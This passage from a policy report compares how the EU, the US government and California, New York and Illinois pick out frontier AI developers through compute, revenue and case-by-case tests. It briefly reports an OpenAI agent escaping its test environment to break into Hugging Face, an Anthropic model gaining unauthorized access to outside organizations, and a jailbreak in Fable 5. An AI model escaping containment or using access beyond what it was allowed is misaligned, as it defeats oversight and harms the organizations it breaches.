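The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. If Tamarack had a turnover of €200 million, 3 percent would be €6 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, about the computing cost of one frontier training run today.

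A provider risks a fine if it breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists other grounds for a fine: ignoring a request for information, answering it misleadingly, refusing access to a model for evaluation and failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

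### Whether the Commission can make a developer slow down

None of the duties in Article 55 requires a provider to slow down. The provider must assess and reduce its model's risks, but it may keep training while it does so, and it needs no approval before release. The Code goes a little further, because signatories of its safety chapter undertake to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A signatory that judged them unacceptable would have to reduce them before continuing. But each company judges by its own criteria, so a competitor with looser criteria could carry on.

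The Commission has stronger powers under Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure it can request:

- steps to comply with the provider's documentation, copyright and representation duties
- measures to reduce risk, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

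A company that fails to comply with such a request risks a fine. Only the second kind of measure requires an evaluation. For a restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably expect strong evidence before upholding such a serious step.

These powers can stop or end a model's release in the EU. Withdrawing a model stops further supply, while recalling it also takes it back from existing users. Neither would prevent Tamarack from selling the same model in Canada or training its successor. Losing European customers might persuade Tamarack to change its plans, depending on how much of its revenue came from Europe. A recall would also have little effect on an open-weight model, because people would still have the copies they had downloaded.

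A limit on training would have to come under the second heading. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, so the Commission could argue that pausing further training was a suitable way to reduce them. Article 93 neither mentions nor excludes such a pause. Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may also open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers to reduce systemic risk. If Tamarack offered to delay a release until it had fixed a security problem, the Commission could perhaps make that promise a legal obligation.

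Even then, the obligation would bind only Tamarack. Article 93 directs the Commission to consider what is necessary for a particular provider, and it contains no rule for choosing between competitors whose models pose similar risks. The Commission could restrict several models if it had grounds against each, but Article 93 does not let it restrict Tamarack's model merely because everyone would be safer if developers moved more slowly.

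### Enforcement since August 2026

In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems in regulated products, but it did not change the rules described here. The Commission's pages, which show the law as of July 27, 2026, mark no changes to Articles 51, 52, 93 or 101. Holistic AI's *Article 55* page, checked against the official text, shows that article unchanged since its adoption. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models therefore took effect on schedule.

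The AI Office first held a year of informal talks with providers about compliance. The European Commission calls these talks its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The AI Office took its first formal step on August 24, when it sent providers a "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office evidently has its own view of which providers are in this group, even without a public list.

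More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web that draws on a Commission briefing of September 1. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency and went especially to companies that had stayed out of the informal talks or had not published a summary of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

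The Commission has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. Together, these two teams have a little over two people for each provider that received a request. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the organization Pour Demain that the office have 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030. It would have far fewer even with the new posts. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that has urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

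Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave it a reason to do so. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says that OpenAI and Anthropic received these requests because the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. None of these accounts mentions a fine or a measure under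 Article 93.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market, which could exclude an accident during testing. But Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. The answer may depend on whether the same models were already on the market in the EU, and the Commission has declined to say which versions were available there.

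## How the United States government has picked out developers since 2023

The US federal government, like the EU, began with a published compute threshold, but later dropped it. A 2023 executive order required reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the summer of 2026, officials were deciding model by model who could use the newest systems, under criteria they have not published. Congress passed no law for either approach, so both relied on presidential orders and older laws written for other purposes.

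### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set three thresholds for reporting:

| What a company had or planned | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | 10²⁶ operations in training |
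| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data center | top speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because they are much smaller than chatbots but might still help someone design a dangerous pathogen. About 530 A100 chips running at top speed could reach it in a week. The government could use the cluster threshold to identify who could carry out a very large run, even if none had started. A cluster at that threshold, running at top speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

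The order required the Commerce Department to write its own technical definitions and update them regularly. The three thresholds applied only until the department had written those definitions.

A company with a model above its threshold had to tell the government about:

- any training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from tampering and theft
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
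- the results of adversarial tests, also called red-teaming, for dangers such as help with biological weapons

The order required owners of large clusters to report the clusters' location and total computing power. The legal basis for the reporting rules was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing national defense supplies that also lets the government demand information from industry. The rules did not let officials block or delay a model.

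In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent version of the rule. Companies would have reported every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. BIS never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

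Grok-3, the first known model above the order's main threshold of 10²⁶, came out a month after the order was revoked. While the order was in force, companies may still have reported training runs they were planning.

### The export rule on model weights

In its last days, the Biden administration also used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt mainly with chips, but it would also have required a license to export the weights of a model trained with more than that many operations, unless the developer had published them for anyone to download. The executive order had only required developers who crossed the threshold to file a report.

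BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The administration promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that neither its form nor its timing was clear. At that point, no federal rule picked out developers by training compute.

### The June 2026 order

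The administration returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On May 5, several developers agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to new models before release. According to EY, the White House shelved a first draft of an executive order after officials and companies objected that it might hold back innovation. According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that draft allowed 90 days for government review, and the version Trump signed on June 2 allows 30.

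Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models". It sets no compute threshold or other numerical cutoff for identifying them. Instead, it directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the ability to carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as covered, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body.

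The order also had agencies design a voluntary framework by August 1. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving early access to "trusted partners", such as banks or power grid operators, which the developer can help choose. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after the partners receive the model.

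A benchmark like this can identify a dangerous model that is small or cheap to train, but only once the model exists. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service adds that the framework could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

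Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two Anthropic models without using the new process. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards for public use. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a directive to block all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) puts the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

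The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that researchers at Amazon had found in Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the two sides disagreed about how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it could help make a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

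Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he named CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. Rozenshtein nonetheless calls the letter "standardless". Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell how serious the jailbreak had to be.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires a particular company to get a license for a certain kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that a new regulation usually needs. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

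Its legal basis was uncertain. Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and had said that potential access to a technology did not by itself count as a release. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

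Commerce could argue that access counts as a release because a foreign company could use a model's answers to distill a copy of it. The Harvard Law Review considers this argument weak because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude the machine-readable form of software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and identified no such answers. The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although its restrictions applied to foreigners from every country. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, challenged the directive in court on June 23.

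Commerce eased the restrictions in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on June 26 the department let a list of companies and agencies use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned the next day. According to GovCon Wire, Anthropic had made four commitments to the government, including one to expand access to its models before release.

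The directive interrupted Anthropic's sales and may have slowed its research by shutting out foreign employees, but it did not order the company to stop training models. Meanwhile, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder restriction on June 26. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it began with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* puts it more softly, saying that OpenAI had "shared" the companies' participation with the government.

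OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement as a long-term default, because it kept the model from people who needed it, including those who defend computer systems. The company said GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out complete attacks, and fell below the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. The government approved a broad launch on July 8, 12 days after the preview began.

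Officials intervened in these releases weeks before the benchmark and the framework were due, so they acted without the designation process that the June order called for.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

No US law requires a developer to get a license before releasing a model, but critics argue that developers now need one in practice.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that several steps together create such a system, though no single one does. The government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The action against Anthropic also showed other developers what might happen if they refused a request.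 OpenAI limited its release two weeks later and then waited for approval.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. He objects to a president using this power in secret and without clear authority from Congress.

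Critics with other politics reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, called the June order a de facto licensing regime and treated the two restrictions as confirmation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst kind of licensing because officials act arbitrarily and only after a release. By contrast, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order created the basis of a workable system but should have made it mandatory.

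The administration says the framework is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the June order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Kessler described the letter to Anthropic as a use of existing export powers that needed no review by other departments. He expected more rules on frontier releases but told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

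Kessler also gave the critics one of their better arguments in his testimony. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick likewise wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

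As the administration says, the June order does not require a developer to obtain approval. But a company that expects an export ban if it goes ahead without approval has nearly as much reason to wait as one that legally needs a license, so "licensing" is a fair description of the arrangement in June and July 2026. It is less clear whether that description still applied once the framework was ready, because the government has not published the terms.

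### A published number or case-by-case decisions

The two methods also came with different powers. Executive Order 14110 could only require companies to file reports, while the 2026 restrictions kept models off the market. Some of the differences between the two methods come from these powers rather than from how the government chose the developers.

Under the 2023 order, a company could calculate in advance whether training a model would take more than 10²⁶ operations. In 2026, developers could not be as certain of how they would be regulated, even if they were in close contact with officials. OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect to have to start with about 20 companies, subject to government approval. By late June, some in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to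 PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

Case-by-case decisions can be much faster. Commerce proposed its quarterly reporting rule more than ten months after Biden's order and still had not finished it four months later, when Trump revoked the order. The letter to Anthropic took effect within hours. A government needs that speed when it discovers a serious danger after a model's release. A compute threshold would not help with a danger such as a jailbreak, which does not change the model's training compute. But acting quickly leaves little time to check the facts or choose a narrower measure. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes this problem to the lack of a standard way to evaluate models and of proportionate remedies for unsafe ones.

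The 2023 thresholds were public, though the companies' reports were not. In 2026, the benchmark is classified, and "is informed" letters are confidential unless someone releases them, as when Bloomberg published Anthropic's on June 16. The framework is also secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

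Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published cyber benchmark could help attackers, and developers might train their models to score just below the threshold. These risks are a weaker reason to hide who makes the decisions, how long a decision may take or how a company can appeal.

Secrecy also makes favoritism harder to detect. Officials could set a compute threshold to catch one company and spare another, but everyone could see the number and ask why they chose it. Conner warns that a president could now hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give one political party early access as a "trusted partner". He does not allege that either has happened.

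There was some reason to suspect that the government had treated Anthropic unfairly. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and the defense secretary publicly celebrated the letter. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken that suspicion, and Axios took them as a sign that the government was no longer singling Anthropic out. However, the government sent OpenAI a request before it released its model, while it sent Anthropic a binding order after release. That difference might reflect hostility, or it might reflect the jailbreak and Anthropic's reported refusal to withdraw the model. Neither explanation can be ruled out, because there is no published standard against which to compare the two cases.

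## State laws that combine compute with revenue

While the federal government moved away from a published threshold, California, New York and Illinois each passed a law that uses one. All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### SB 1047 and its veto

The financial test dates back to S.B. 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Its supporters could therefore promise startups and universities that they would not have to comply.

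In 2024, the two conditions covered nearly the same models. At the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. But if prices fell at the rate that Erben and colleagues cite, $100 million would buy about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations two years later. The bill would then not cover a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, because training it would cost less than $100 million.

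The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the most controversial duties that S.B. 1047 would have placed on developers. Before training a covered model, developers would have needed safety protocols, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. They would also have needed a yearly outside audit and had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the cost threshold.

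Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar criticism, that such thresholds miss smaller models that gain worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

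Newsom was right that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, but the law he signed a year later has the same compute threshold as the bill he vetoed. The main change was a lighter burden on companies above the threshold. This means less unnecessary work for developers of harmless models, but the law still doesn't cover dangerous models below the threshold.

### The two tiers of SB 53

S.B. 53 defines a "frontier developer" as any person or company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition includes a company that has started a run and intends to use that much compute, so the law can apply before the run finishes. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million, from AI or any other source, in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that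 have the same owner.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A frontier developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff for raising serious concerns.

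Large frontier developers have further duties:

- They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, review it every year, and follow it.
- Their transparency reports must summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models.
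- They must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers within the company.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

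Legislators weakened the bill considerably as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two days before the final votes were due, lists the concessions to opponents. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The compute and revenue thresholds can therefore change only if legislators pass a new bill.

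The penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large frontier developers. A smaller developer that never published a transparency report would be breaking the law, but the state could not fine it under that clause. Even for large developers, the fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, whereas the EU's maximum is 3 percent of turnover.

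A company's framework might include a promise not to release a model above some level of danger until it has better safeguards. S.B. 53 makes that promise enforceable, because failing to follow the framework is a violation. But the fine is small, so a company under pressure from a rival might break the promise anyway. It could also rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

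### From training cost to revenue in New York

New York's RAISE Act initially used a test based on spending instead of revenue. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. IBM and Meta still objected that the bill would burden small developers. According to PYMNTS, Assemblyman Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill, replied that it would reach only the very largest AI companies.

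Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced nearly all of the act's text with California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that they replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

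The clause on distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train and the ban on releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" were also removed. Gluck identified the ban as a major difference from California's law. Without it, none of the three state laws lets officials keep a dangerous model off the market.

Revenue is easier to check than training cost because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. The cost of a training run depends on how a developer values chips it owns or discounts from a cloud partner. But training cost has some connection with what a model can do, while revenue mostly shows whether a company can afford to comply.

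The revenue threshold is a sensible way to protect small businesses. As computing gets cheaper, more startups will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, and the threshold will keep them in the lighter tier. But it is a poor way to identify dangerous developers, because a company can build a highly capable model years before earning much from it.

### How the three laws compare

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with S.B. 315, the first of these state laws to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and on the texts of the New York and Illinois laws.

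| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Money line for large developers | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Duties of all frontier developers | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
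| Extra duties of large developers | Safety framework and risk summaries | The same, plus registration every two years | The same, plus yearly registration and a yearly outside audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

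A developer that complies with one of these laws will already meet most of the requirements of the others. New York's law differs mainly in who administers it. The state created an office to do so within its Department of Financial Services, which can also issue further rules.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to report whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and can see unredacted documents. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework accepts too much risk, so a company could pass with a lax framework or fail because it missed the higher standard in a strict one. The audit is still an improvement on California's system, which does not require an outsider to check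 whether a company did what it promised.

Illinois will also publish a list of the companies in its upper tier, which the EU has not yet done. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies the company and its main owners. The state's emergency management agency must publish the names of the companies that have filed. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Because the list includes only companies that have filed, a company missing from it might be outside the tier or might be breaking the law.

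### Three developers under the tests

A software company with $20 billion in revenue that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations is above both thresholds and owes every duty in all three states, assuming it offers the model there. If its largest model had taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations, it would owe none of them, however capable the model was. The EU would still presume that the model posed systemic risk. Tamarack's large model would also fall between the EU and state compute thresholds.

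The revenue need not come from AI. A supermarket chain with enough revenue would become a large frontier developer as soon as it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A parent company's revenue also counts, so a small laboratory that trained such a model would qualify if a big corporation owned it. Google DeepMind would qualify even if it sold nothing.

The second developer is an independent laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors and trained an equally large model, but has no product. Investment does not count as revenue, so the laboratory is only a frontier developer. It does not need a safety framework or an audit, and it does not have to tell the state about risks from its internal use of the model. It does not have to publish a transparency report unless it releases the model to outsiders. It must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses in the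 California and Illinois laws do not apply to it.

This laboratory's run would have cost about $350 million at 2024 rental prices and about $190 million at prices two years later, both above the $100 million line in New York's original test. By switching to revenue, New York moved a laboratory at the technical frontier into the lighter tier.

Suppose the laboratory releases its first product in January 2027 and earns $2 billion that year. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028. Illinois allows another 90 days, until the end of March, before the audit requirement applies. By then, millions of people could have been using the laboratory's model for more than a year.

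The last case is a startup that downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with another 10²². Under all three laws, a model's compute includes both its original training and later fine-tuning, so the modified model is above 10²⁶. But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the term "frontier developer" to a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and California's definition has the same limit. The startup itself used only one ten-thousandth of that amount, so it appears to be outside both laws.

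Illinois's definition is less clear. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications count the computing power used in the original training run. The more natural reading is that the startup must supply the computing power itself, since otherwise thousands of small companies could become frontier developers by making minor changes to a model. The uncertainty matters more for a bank with billions in revenue that fine-tunes the same model, because under the broader reading it would be a large frontier developer and would need an annual audit.

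A university that fine-tuned the model would be in the same position as the startup. If it trained a model from scratch using more than 10²⁶ operations, whether the laws covered it could depend on whether the university was public or private. New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organization, which seems to include private universities and exclude state ones. New York also appears to exempt academic research and the Empire AI consortium, a group of research institutions that share a computing center, according to BillTrack50's summary of the amendments (2026).

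Very few companies meet the tests for the upper tier. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also reports a worry that companies will stay just below one of the thresholds to avoid the duties. This is hard to do with revenue, since splitting a company in two doesn't help if both halves have the same owner, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework. Staying just below the compute threshold, at 9 × 10²⁵ operations for example, is more plausible for a developer whose model would have been near it anyway.

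### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball (who has since joined OpenAI) and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed going further than these laws. They argued that frontier rules should apply to large AI companies as a whole instead of to particular models. A government could identify these companies by, for example, their annual spending on AI research and development.

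They argue in part that training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. A company's total spending is less sensitive to changes in training method, and it also covers experiments and other research outside the final training run.

They also point out that many of the dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. Poor security may let a thief steal model weights, and managers may ignore employees' warnings. A company might use an unreleased model to speed up its own research for months before the public hears of it. Governments already supervise banks and insurers as institutions, without writing separate rules for each loan or policy.

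S.B. 53 already partly regulates how a company behaves, through its requirements for frameworks, internal-use summaries and employee protections. But these requirements apply only once a company has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that spent billions on a dozen highly capable models, each just below that threshold, would have no obligations under the laws of any of the three states. A spending test would cover such a developer.

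A spending test would do less to address small companies with dangerous models. Suppose the first developer to reach some dangerous ability spends $1 billion on it, and training becomes three times as efficient each year, a rate within the range given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Another company could reach the same ability for about $110 million after two years or $37 million after three. Distillation could lower the cost further. If that company released its model's weights, good conduct by the big developers would not help much. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly included a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

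The two positions can be combined. Big companies are likely to reach a new danger first, so rules for companies give the government some warning and a few years to prepare. After that, the government needs a way to deal with individual models, whoever made them. The EU can do this by designating a model below the threshold, but the three states have no way to do it.

### The first year of SB 53

S.B. 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state tries to verify what they say. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster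 than detailed rules can.

The law's most serious test so far was the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face. Legislators had worried about this kind of event, but S.B. 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a very high threshold. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer would fit none of them.

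The gap was partly deliberate. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one of the concessions of September 2025 limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. New York and Illinois copied the narrower definition, so their 72-hour deadlines would not have helped.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen S.B. 53, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Constantin writes that OpenAI had opposed the law, but Brookings found that the company had not opposed it and had mainly wanted federal rules to prevent a patchwork of state laws.

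*Trust but Verify* also concludes that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It recommends that the state build up its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It treats which companies the law should cover as a question California still has to settle while implementing the law.

The first official evidence is due by January 1, 2027. By that date, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Department of Technology must report whether the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue are still appropriate.

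## How companies identify themselves under the Seoul commitments

Companies take on duties under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by signing them. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on May 21, 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul. No authority checked whether the signatories were frontier developers, whereas the EU, the US government and the three states all decide which developers have extra duties.

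### What the signatories promised

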